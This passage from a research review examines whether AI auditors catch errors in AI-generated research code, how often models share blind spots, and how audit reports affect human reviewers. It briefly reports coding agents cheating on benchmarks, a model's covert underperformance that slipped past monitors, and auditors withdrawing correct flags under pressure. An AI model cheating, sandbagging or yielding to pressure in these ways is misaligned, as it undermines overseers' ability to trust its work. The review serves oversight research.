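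Suppose 30 of 100 projects contain a serious error, and the auditor never flags sound work. If it catches 80% of the flawed projects, it passes 6 flawed projects and 70 sound ones, so about 8% of the projects it passes are flawed. If misunderstandings it shares with the research agent cut its recall to 20%, it passes 24 flawed projects, and about 26% of the projects it passes are flawed, compared with 30% before the audit.

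How often an auditor misses the same errors as the research agent depends on how the two models are related. A model that checks its own work still has the misunderstandings it had when it did the work, but a fresh reading can catch slips such as a misspelt column name, because these vary from one attempt to the next. Two models of one family come from the same developer and probably share training data and methods. Models of different families share less, but they all learn from much of the same public text and code. If popular tutorials split recordings wrongly, models of every family may have learned to do the same.

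### How to measure shared errors

Two accurate models agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use the example of two models that are each right on 90% of questions. By chance alone, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An established measure called error consistency subtracts this chance agreement:

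k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means that the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 means that the two models are always right or wrong together. Here are invented results for two auditors that each checked 100 flawed projects:

| | B flags | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| A misses | 5 | 25 | 30 |
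| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The auditors agree on 80 of the 100 projects. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, so k is 0.26 / 0.46, or about 0.57. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 12 projects, so together they would find 88. In the table, both miss 25, so together they find only 75.

Some errors are hard for any reader to spot, so a high k doesn't prove that two models share a misunderstanding. The evidence is stronger if both models give the *same* wrong answer when several wrong answers are possible.

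### The same wrong answers on exam questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They counted how often both models chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer, observed | Increase if both models come from one company |
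|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 33% | 60% | 2.2 points |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 13% | 42% | 6.6 points |

Once other differences between the models, such as their accuracy, are accounted for (last column), switching to another company's model seems to remove only a small part of the overlap. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

A different company name doesn't guarantee a different model either. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. CrossAudit won't run if the writing and auditing models come from the same company, but it compares only the names in its settings, so it would accept such a pair.

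Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark other models' answers to 8,707 hard exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

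Kim and colleagues attribute such generous marking to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A research agent's auditor could pass a faulty split for the same reason. But exam questions differ from audits because they offer a few fixed options, some written to be tempting, while an auditor has to find the problem. Errors in the answer key also inflate the measured overlap in errors, because two models that both give the correct answer then count as sharing a mistake. The models in both studies are now old.

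### Does an auditor from another family do better on code?

Direct evidence about code came later. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a survey of research on AI code review, found no paper that had measured the failures shared by a model that writes code and a model that reviews it without outside evidence.

Dong's CrossAudit studies come close. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all the code, and auditors from its own family and from OpenAI read it. These are the results for the 110 defective general-purpose functions after eight readings:

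| Auditor | Relation to the writer | Defective functions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Different family | 33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Same model | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Same family | 4 |

These numbers seem to favour a different family, but Sonnet also raised fewer false alarms than Terra, and counting advisory findings reverses their ranking.

The software also ran both Claude models, but not Terra, at a setting that makes a model's answers nearly identical from one reading to the next, so rereading could add little to their results. Between the first and the eighth reading, recall rose by 19.3 points for Terra and 3.0 for Sonnet, which widened Terra's lead from 10.1 points to 26.4. Because the model and the setting changed together, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from each.

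Dong's study of scientific code avoids part of this problem because Haiku ran at its default setting there. When the task description named a single step, Terra flagged 61.7% of the defective programs and 19.8% of the sound ones in one reading. After eight readings, Haiku had flagged 25.9% of the defective programs and 18.0% of the sound ones. So at a similar false-alarm rate, Terra, the other family's model, caught more than twice as many defective programs.

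Even this doesn't show that Haiku misses errors because they are the kind it makes itself. Haiku is a small model and might have done just as badly on code by GPT. The overlap between its misses and Terra's doesn't settle the question either. After eight readings by each model, Haiku had flagged three of the 22 defective programs that Terra missed. At its overall rate it would have flagged about six, but a difference of three programs could easily be chance.

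In a fairer test, models from both families write code and then review their own and each other's work. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a final program. Hidden tests checked whether the draft and the final program worked.

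| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own failed drafts, so a model can correct many of its own errors. Claude fixed five more of those drafts than GPT-5.5 did. This may be because a model reviewing its own code tends to miss the errors it made when writing it. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the stronger programmer, since its own drafts passed 91% of the time and GPT-5.5's passed 72%. If models do tend to miss their own errors, GPT-5.5 should have fixed more of Claude's failed drafts than Claude did. The two did equally well, but there were only ten such drafts, so a moderate advantage could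 have gone unnoticed.

The reviewers also wrote programs instead of flagging errors, so some of these fixes were new attempts at the problem. In one case, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the testing software from reading the program. Review by a model from the other family could also do harm. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a sound method with one that failed.

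Dong describes a case in which Claude found its own mistake after automated checks and reviewers had missed it. In one of the CrossAudit studies, which Claude ran, its software showed the auditor the wrong program in 384 readings. The checks passed because they tested only whether the program was the same under every condition. Claude noticed the mistake later, when a program on a results sheet returned the correct answer even though it had supposedly got that answer wrong.

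### A second family or a second reading

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a second review by the same model with one by a different model. The material was ten programs, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. In one comparison, a new session of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 57%. Two Claude reviews together found 64, or 43%.

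The two families still missed the same errors more often than chance predicts. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses were unrelated, they would have shared about 54, but they shared 65, which gives a k of about 0.31.

Part of the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its belonging to a different model family. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and one review from each family found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. On the ten programs alone, Claude had a higher F1 than any model from another family, the opposite of what we would expect from shared blind spots.

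However, the planted errors are a poor test of shared misunderstanding because Claude inserted them itself, in separate sessions. A model that can write an error on request probably recognises it as an error. The scoring may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because it matched reviews to errors partly by Korean keywords, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in the main comparison in English.

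Auditors from another model family can also raise false alarms. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false flags from the other families to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist. Claude Code made the same kind of error at Agents4Science when it claimed that real OpenAI models didn't exist.

Comparing model families requires repeated reviews by the same model as a baseline. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) describes a code review in which Codex and Claude Opus each found problems the other missed. Neither model reviewed the code twice, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

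### Why eight readings found only 30%

Repeated readings show how much a single auditor's misses overlap from one attempt to the next. In Dong's study of general-purpose code, one reading by GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective functions on average. If all the defects were equally visible and the readings were independent, the share caught at least once in eight readings would be

1 − (1 − 0.107)⁸ ≈ 0.60

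Terra caught 30.0%, half of that. The defects clearly weren't equally easy to spot, and Terra mostly found the same ones again in later readings. Dong's figures imply that it flagged the 16 functions it caught more than once in nearly five of the eight readings on average, and never flagged 77 others.

Some of the 77 may be hard to spot. A defect with a 2% chance of detection in each reading has an 85% chance of being missed in all eight. The auditors found more defects with more readings. The first three that Dong combined, two OpenAI models and Haiku, missed 57 of the 110 defects in 20 readings. After 40 readings by five models from the same two companies, 32 defects were still undetected.

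Unclear specifications probably explain many of the rest. Suppose the instructions ask for the most common word in a text but don't mention ties. The writer and the auditor may both assume that the code should return the first of the tied words, while the hidden test accepts only the last. Scoring counts this as an error that both models missed, although neither contradicted the instructions. Claude and GPT-6 Astra put 44 of the 57 missed defects in this group. A third model, which answered a somewhat different question, put the number at 38, but it contradicted itself on four of eleven repeated cases. No person checked these judgements.

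Dong then tested the explanation on 32 of the 44 cases. A model saw the inputs on which the program failed, but not the expected answers, and added a rule to the instructions. An auditor then reread the unchanged code. It diagnosed none of the 32 defects with the original instructions, none with placebo text of the same length as the rule, and nine with the rule. It diagnosed none of the defects in the 23 cases where the model's rule contradicted the hidden test.

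The nine successes came from only five programming problems, so this is weak support. The 23 wrong guesses may mean that models tend to read unclear instructions in the same way, which would be a kind of shared error. Research instructions are often vaguer than programming exercises. If the biologist in the bird project asks for "a test set" without saying that it should contain new recordings, the research agent and its auditor could both accept a random split of the clips.

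These explanations don't rule out a shared misunderstanding of the code itself, but Dong's data can't isolate one. Isolating it would require defects that clearly break the instructions, and several model families that both write and audit the code.

### When auditors from three families agree

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., October 2026) provides the most reassuring evidence. The researchers asked four coding agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. An auditor then checked each agent's trajectory and files for cheating, such as tuning on test data, changing the evaluation script or typing in results. The main auditor, Claude Opus 4.6, belonged to the same model family as two of the agents.

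To check for bias, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each audit 40 trajectories. All 120 verdicts were "clean". Each auditor also caught the cheating in five trajectories from an earlier trial in which the agents were known to have cheated. Human reviewers found the 15 reports on those cases accurate and agreed with every verdict in 15 reports on clean runs.

The five known cases show that a model from any family can catch cheating by agents. But they were severe cases that the researchers already knew about, so they don't test whether a model can catch errors that everyone overlooks. The sample is also so small that an auditor that catches only 55% of such cases would catch all five about one time in 20.

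The 40 clean trajectories can't be used to tell whether auditors miss the same errors. If no auditor flags anything, observed and chance agreement are both 1, so k is 0 divided by 0. Three auditors that missed the same errors would produce the same table as three perfect auditors. There may also have been little to find, because Zhong and colleagues had removed the agents' access to the test data after the earlier trial. The human check helps, but even if 18% of the clean verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 15 would contain no wrong ones about one time in 20.

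The audit also looked for misconduct, which often leaves signs in an agent's written reasoning, rather than honest mistakes such as a wrong formula. Covertly poor work may be harder to catch. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed such work by GPT-6 Astra.

Auditors agree much less when they have to judge ordinary experiments. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 audit 412 small experiments that research agents had proposed and other agents had carried out. Cohen's kappa, which has the same form as k but compares the auditors' verdicts with each other, was as follows:

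| Question | Claude and Grok | GPT and Grok | Claude and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the experiment follow its plan? | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Was the evidence valid? | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Kappa can be low even when auditors usually give the same verdict, because most of these experiments were sound. If two auditors each flag 5% of experiments and have a kappa of 0.09, they still agree on about 91% of them, but they rarely flag the same experiment. So for departures from the plan, the three models seem to apply very different criteria for what counts as an error, or to detect different errors.

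Auditors that flag different problems may also miss different errors, so combining them could help. But without a list of the real errors, nobody can tell which flags were right. Kanke accepted the majority verdict, which excludes any problem that only one auditor noticed. In a small test with planted defects, the majority flagged eight of ten faulty experiments and none of the ten originals.

The same study contains a hint that model family still matters among recent models. Each research agent ranked its own five experiments by how worthwhile they were, and other models from the same company agreed with its ranking more than models from other companies did. But such rankings are matters of taste, so the agreement doesn't show that the models miss the same errors.

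### Different evidence for the auditor

Using another model helps less if both models see the same misleading evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* cites an experiment from September 2026 with 2,880 scenarios. When several different models voted after reading the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% with independent sources of evidence. The experiment did not test audits of research code, but shared evidence should cause the same problem there. Three models that read only the research agent's summary can all accept the same false claim in it.

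Running the code gives an auditor new evidence, but a model that writes its own tests can build its misunderstandings into them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes work in which models' tests mostly checked for mistakes typical of models and neglected those that people make. In the bird project, an auditor that sees nothing wrong with splitting a recording between the two sets could test whether any clip appears in both. The test would pass, because the sets contain different clips from the same recordings.

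The random-label test would expose the leak even if the auditor did not understand recordings. But an auditor that finds no problem with the split has little reason to run the test. So it would have to be a fixed step in every audit of a trained classifier, enforced by a person or a deterministic check.

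## Do people check research better with a model's audit report?

A human reviewer with an audit report can reject its wrong flags and look for errors it missed. Whether reviewers do this depends on how much they trust the report. *Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, without enough checking. In the bird project, a reviewer who accepts the wrong flag about the learning rate without opening the trajectory makes an *error of commission*. A reviewer who doesn't open `evaluate.py` because the report has no flag about it makes an *error of omission* and misses that the program drops short clips.

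Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found two forms of automation bias in an experiment with a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). People with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it didn't announce and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

How much omission costs depends on how good the auditor is. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 40% of the errors, and the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the auditor's. Together they would find these shares:

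| Auditor's recall | Reviewer also reads everything | Reviewer checks only the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 30% |
| 80% | 88% | 80% |

A reviewer who checks only the auditor's flags finds fewer errors with the weak auditor than with no help. With the strong auditor, the same reviewer finds twice as many as before, but only errors that the auditor flagged.

### Eight reviewers and an altered paper

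Queen and colleagues ran what appears to be the only controlled experiment in which people audited an agent's research. They had audit agents write an academic paper from the first five rounds of DiscoveryAgent's project on predicting the effects of protein mutations. Language models then proposed 75 false changes to the paper and rated how hard each would be to find. The researchers discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could reasonably find in the time available, which left 36 errors to plant in the paper.

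Eight people were randomly assigned to two groups of four. One group got the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but couldn't use any AI tool. The other group also got the project's checkpoints and an audit agent that could read and search the whole record but couldn't change or rerun anything. Everyone had an hour, which they timed themselves, to list errors as they would in a conference review.

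| | Paper and code only | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported by the group | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The people with the agent found 14 times as many planted errors. The scoring probably doesn't explain the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each finding with the list of planted errors five times, with no indication of which group the finding came from, and gave the same result all five times for 53 of the 54 findings. But only findings that matched the list counted. The other 39 may include real mistakes in the original research, and 20 of them came from the group without the agent.

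The sample is tiny, and Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight people get the agent, and only one of them selects the four best reviewers. So if all four people with the agent outscored all four without it, luck in the assignment would be an unlikely explanation. Even then, four people per group are too few to show whether the usual benefit is 14-fold or twofold.

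A larger sample wouldn't fix the comparison, because the groups differed in more than the audit agent. The first group couldn't use AI tools, which made it a weaker baseline than a typical reviewer in 2026, who can normally use a coding agent. That group also lacked the checkpoints. The planted errors contradicted the code, the agent's logs or both, so some of them may have been impossible to confirm from the code alone. To measure what the audit agent contributes, the researchers would need one group with the checkpoints but no agent, and another with the checkpoints and an ordinary coding agent.

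The study also didn't test the audit agent without a person. That matters because the four people who had the agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors on average. Together they found at most 14 different errors out of 36, so all four missed at least 22. In Queen and colleagues' separate test on altered claims, an auditor working alone made fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims. Its job was easier, because it was given a numbered list of claims and told to judge each one, while the people had to decide what to ask. But the comparison suggests that the one-hour limit may have restricted the reviewers' results more than the agent's ability did. They might have found more errors by telling the agent to check every claim in the paper and then spending the hour on the claims it flagged.

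### 103 teams and twelve published papers

The largest experiment on this question used research done by people, not AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, describe seven one-day events held between February and November 2024. The 288 participants, from master's students to professors, worked in 103 teams. Each team received a published paper in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. They had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code and data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up). The twelve papers used had coding errors that the organisers already knew about but nobody had made public.

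Teams were randomly assigned to one of three groups. Human-only teams couldn't use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and agreed not to read the paper, the code or the data themselves. The models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
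| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Brodeur and colleagues estimate that teams with ChatGPT found 1.02 fewer major errors than human-only teams (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.74), after adjusting for differences such as the event, the software and the participants' seniority. A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in how the code builds the outcome variable. The difference in minor errors could easily be chance. ChatGPT didn't help people reproduce results either.

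Other results from the experiment make that last finding less certain. On average, the teams missed 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. AI-assisted teams did only four percentage points worse than human-only teams on this measure, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in major errors also came largely from the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata, because those teams found more major errors than every other group.

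The evidence for automation bias, an obvious explanation, is weak. In the January 2025 working paper *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur and colleagues reported that AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found more errors, and took this as a sign that some teams had relied on it too much. In the 2026 version, teams that sent fewer prompts found fewer errors. The error counts had changed between versions (for example, from 1.36 to 1.70 major errors for human-only teams), and in the later version none of the differences between light and heavy users was statistically significant.

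The experiment also shows no sign of errors of commission. AI-assisted teams reported slightly fewer false errors than human-only teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Effort may have mattered more, because participants became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did. Teams with ChatGPT may therefore have left the tedious reading to it.

In later focus groups, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times show no speedup. A reviewer's impression that an auditor is helping is therefore weak evidence that it is. The AI-led participants were less happy and described made-up reasoning by ChatGPT, long debugging sessions and fatigue from writing prompts.

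We can learn little from the AI-led condition about what a model can do alone today. ChatGPT could run Python by itself, but the papers' code was in Stata or R, so people could run its code for it when its own attempt failed. Current agents run the original code themselves, and Alizadeh and colleagues say the two they tested reproduced social science findings at considerably higher rates than those reported for earlier general-purpose agents. But they tested whether the agents could reproduce results, not whether they could find errors, and the agents had no human partners.

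Nobody appears to have repeated the three-way comparison with newer models. The result could well change, because an auditor that finds most errors can help even a reviewer who checks only what it flags. Brodeur and colleagues note that in research on decision-making, people working with AI often do no better than the AI alone. An experiment with a current auditor should therefore compare reviewers who have the audit report with the report alone, as well as with reviewers who don't have it.

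If a model doesn't check a study, often nobody will. Reproducing one study costs about $365 on average at ten leading economics journals, according to a paper that Brodeur and colleagues cite. They argue that a model that succeeds 37% of the time could still be useful for screening where nobody would pay for a human review.

### Developers with an automated code review

Code review offers a closer look at how a report affects a reviewer's attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs, from 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic, but avoided bugs that would make a program crash.

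The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, each under a different condition, though some completed fewer. For one program, they worked alone. For another, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or add to. The remaining program came with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote that review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that a tool had generated it. This condition shows how people would work with a tool that finds every planted problem.

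Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised. Those who started from either report mostly commented on the places it mentioned, while developers working alone commented on many different places. Starting from GPT-4's review led developers to report more low-severity problems but no more high-severity ones. Neither report saved time or made developers more confident. Even with the complete report, they had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code.

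The 89% doesn't measure errors of commission, because accepting a correct flag is right. To measure them, the researchers would have had to add false problems to the reports and count how many the developers kept. Acceptance during a single session may also overstate how useful the flags are. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study in which developers readily accepted a model's suggestions at first but later kept only 52% of them. The developers got those suggestions while writing code, so the figure may be different for reviews.

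There is better evidence on errors that a report omits. GPT-4's review changed where people looked, so they could overlook an error it didn't flag. Yet they found about as many serious problems as people without the review, possibly because it pointed them to some and drew them away from others. The experiment also used small programs that any experienced developer could understand, and most of the planted problems would make the code harder to maintain without making its results wrong. Where people look may matter more in a research project with thousands of lines, where nobody can read everything.

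Tufano and colleagues' study is still a standard reference on the subject. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026), a test of code review agents, warned against trusting model-written reviews too much and supported the warning with a controlled study whose findings match theirs. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the finding that even a complete report saved no time is less likely to be out of date, since it didn't depend on GPT-4's ability to find problems.

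More recent studies mostly don't measure how many errors people find. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, developers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model. Even some who said they treated all code alike gave the labelled parts a quick extra look, and several expressed a general mistrust of such code. But looking longer doesn't necessarily mean finding more errors. People who read an audit of a research agent are also reading a model's review of a model's code, and they may trust the review even if they mistrust the code.

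*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) describes an industrial case study in which developers generally preferred reviews led by AI, though this depended partly on how well they knew the code. Brodeur and colleagues' focus groups suggest that preference is a poor measure of accuracy.

None of these code review experiments tests audits of AI-generated research, and the existing deployments don't show whether people check research better with an audit report. At STAI-X 2026, for example, human reviewers approved the agent's requests to authors, but no second group checked the same papers without the agent.

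### Ways to keep people checking

One remedy is to have the reviewer read some of the work before opening the audit report. Tufano and colleagues' results give a reason to try this, since developers without a report looked in more varied places. In the example at the start of this section, reading everything instead of only the flagged parts raises the share of errors found by 28 percentage points with the weak auditor, but by only eight points with the strong one. The benefit shrinks as auditors improve, but the reading takes just as long. For a large project, it would make sense to read only the files on which the main conclusion depends, such as the bird project's `prepare_data.py` and `evaluate.py`.

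An experiment on a different task supports this. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice on the nutrients in meals. In one, people had to make their own decision before seeing the advice. Such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, so reviewers may skip making their own judgment first if it is optional. A conference could require it by releasing the audit report only after a reviewer has submitted some notes.

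Attaching evidence to each flag should make wrong flags easier to reject. The flag about the learning rate cites the paper and the configuration file, but a reviewer who also saw the command that started the training would know that the flag is wrong. Experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), using mazes, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the advice much easier to check. These results suggest that flags should come with something the reviewer can test, such as a line number or a short program, and not just a persuasive paragraph.

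No experiment seems to have tested whether people check research better with a model's audit report. The researchers who judged AuditOwl's findings rejected very few, but Iversen and colleagues don't report adding false findings to the set. We therefore can't tell whether the small programs attached to many findings helped the researchers judge those findings or only reassured them. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI* notes a lack of research on making AI-generated code reviews more transparent.

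Attaching evidence to flags also doesn't help reviewers find errors that the auditor missed, because those errors have no flags. A report with few or no flags therefore needs to list the files the auditor read in full, the files it skipped, the checks it ran and the claims it couldn't test. The Agents4Science audit of submission 284 did part of this by marking the files that the auditor hadn't read in detail, and a reviewer short of time could start with those.

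Errors can also spread from one stage of an audit to the next if a person approves an early stage too quickly. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent links a code change to the wrong problem report. The developer approves the link without checking it, and later agents then summarise the change wrongly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. A research audit that begins by matching claims to code could fail in the same way. If it matches the bird paper's accuracy claim to an old evaluation script, its later findings may describe that script accurately but be irrelevant to the claim. Reviewers should probably check these early matches before they read the flags.

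There is some direct but anecdotal evidence that questioning the auditor can remove wrong flags and uncover errors the reviewer hadn't yet seen. In Queen and colleagues' experiment, the audit agent told one participant that the paper contained a numerical inconsistency. The participant pointed to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the flag because the two numbers measured different quantities. Another participant asked for an audit of the methods, which showed that the paper and the code disagreed about numerical precision. That participant added the discrepancy to the list of findings.

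Outside the experiment, audit agents helped narrow a conclusion in the project's genetics study. DiscoveryAgent had reported that a certain class of genes was especially rich in possible drug targets. A follow-up with audit agents adjusted for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene, which the original analysis had not done. After the adjustment, the association held only for small-molecule drugs. An auditor that just compared the report with the record would have missed the problem, because the record contained the same oversight.

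An auditor may withdraw a correct flag when a reviewer questions it, since language models are known to change correct answers under pressure from a user. Queen and colleagues describe one withdrawal that seems justified, but they don't report how often their agent withdrew correct flags. A simple experiment could measure this by having people challenge correct and incorrect flags equally firmly and comparing how often the auditor withdraws each kind. Until someone does that, a reviewer should ask for the line of code or log entry that shows whether the flag is correct, and treat the flag as unresolved if the auditor withdraws it without new evidence.

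The remaining remedy is to plant errors during ordinary work so that reviewers stay alert. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans and telling the screener afterwards. For research audits, an organiser could add an incorrect flag to some reports and delete a correct flag from others. The added flags would test whether reviewers accept false findings (commission), and the deleted flags would test whether they miss errors the report leaves out (omission). Neither Tufano and colleagues nor Queen and colleagues separated these two kinds of mistake. None of the experiments in this section tests whether planting errors improves reviewers' attention.

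Deleting flags from audit reports would at least measure how often reviewers notice the omissions, although not very precisely for one person. If a reviewer notices three of ten deleted flags, the 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Pooling 200 deleted flags across all reviewers, with 60 noticed, would narrow the interval to roughly 24% to 37%. The organiser would also have to record every change to the flags and correct the reports before any author or editor acted on them.
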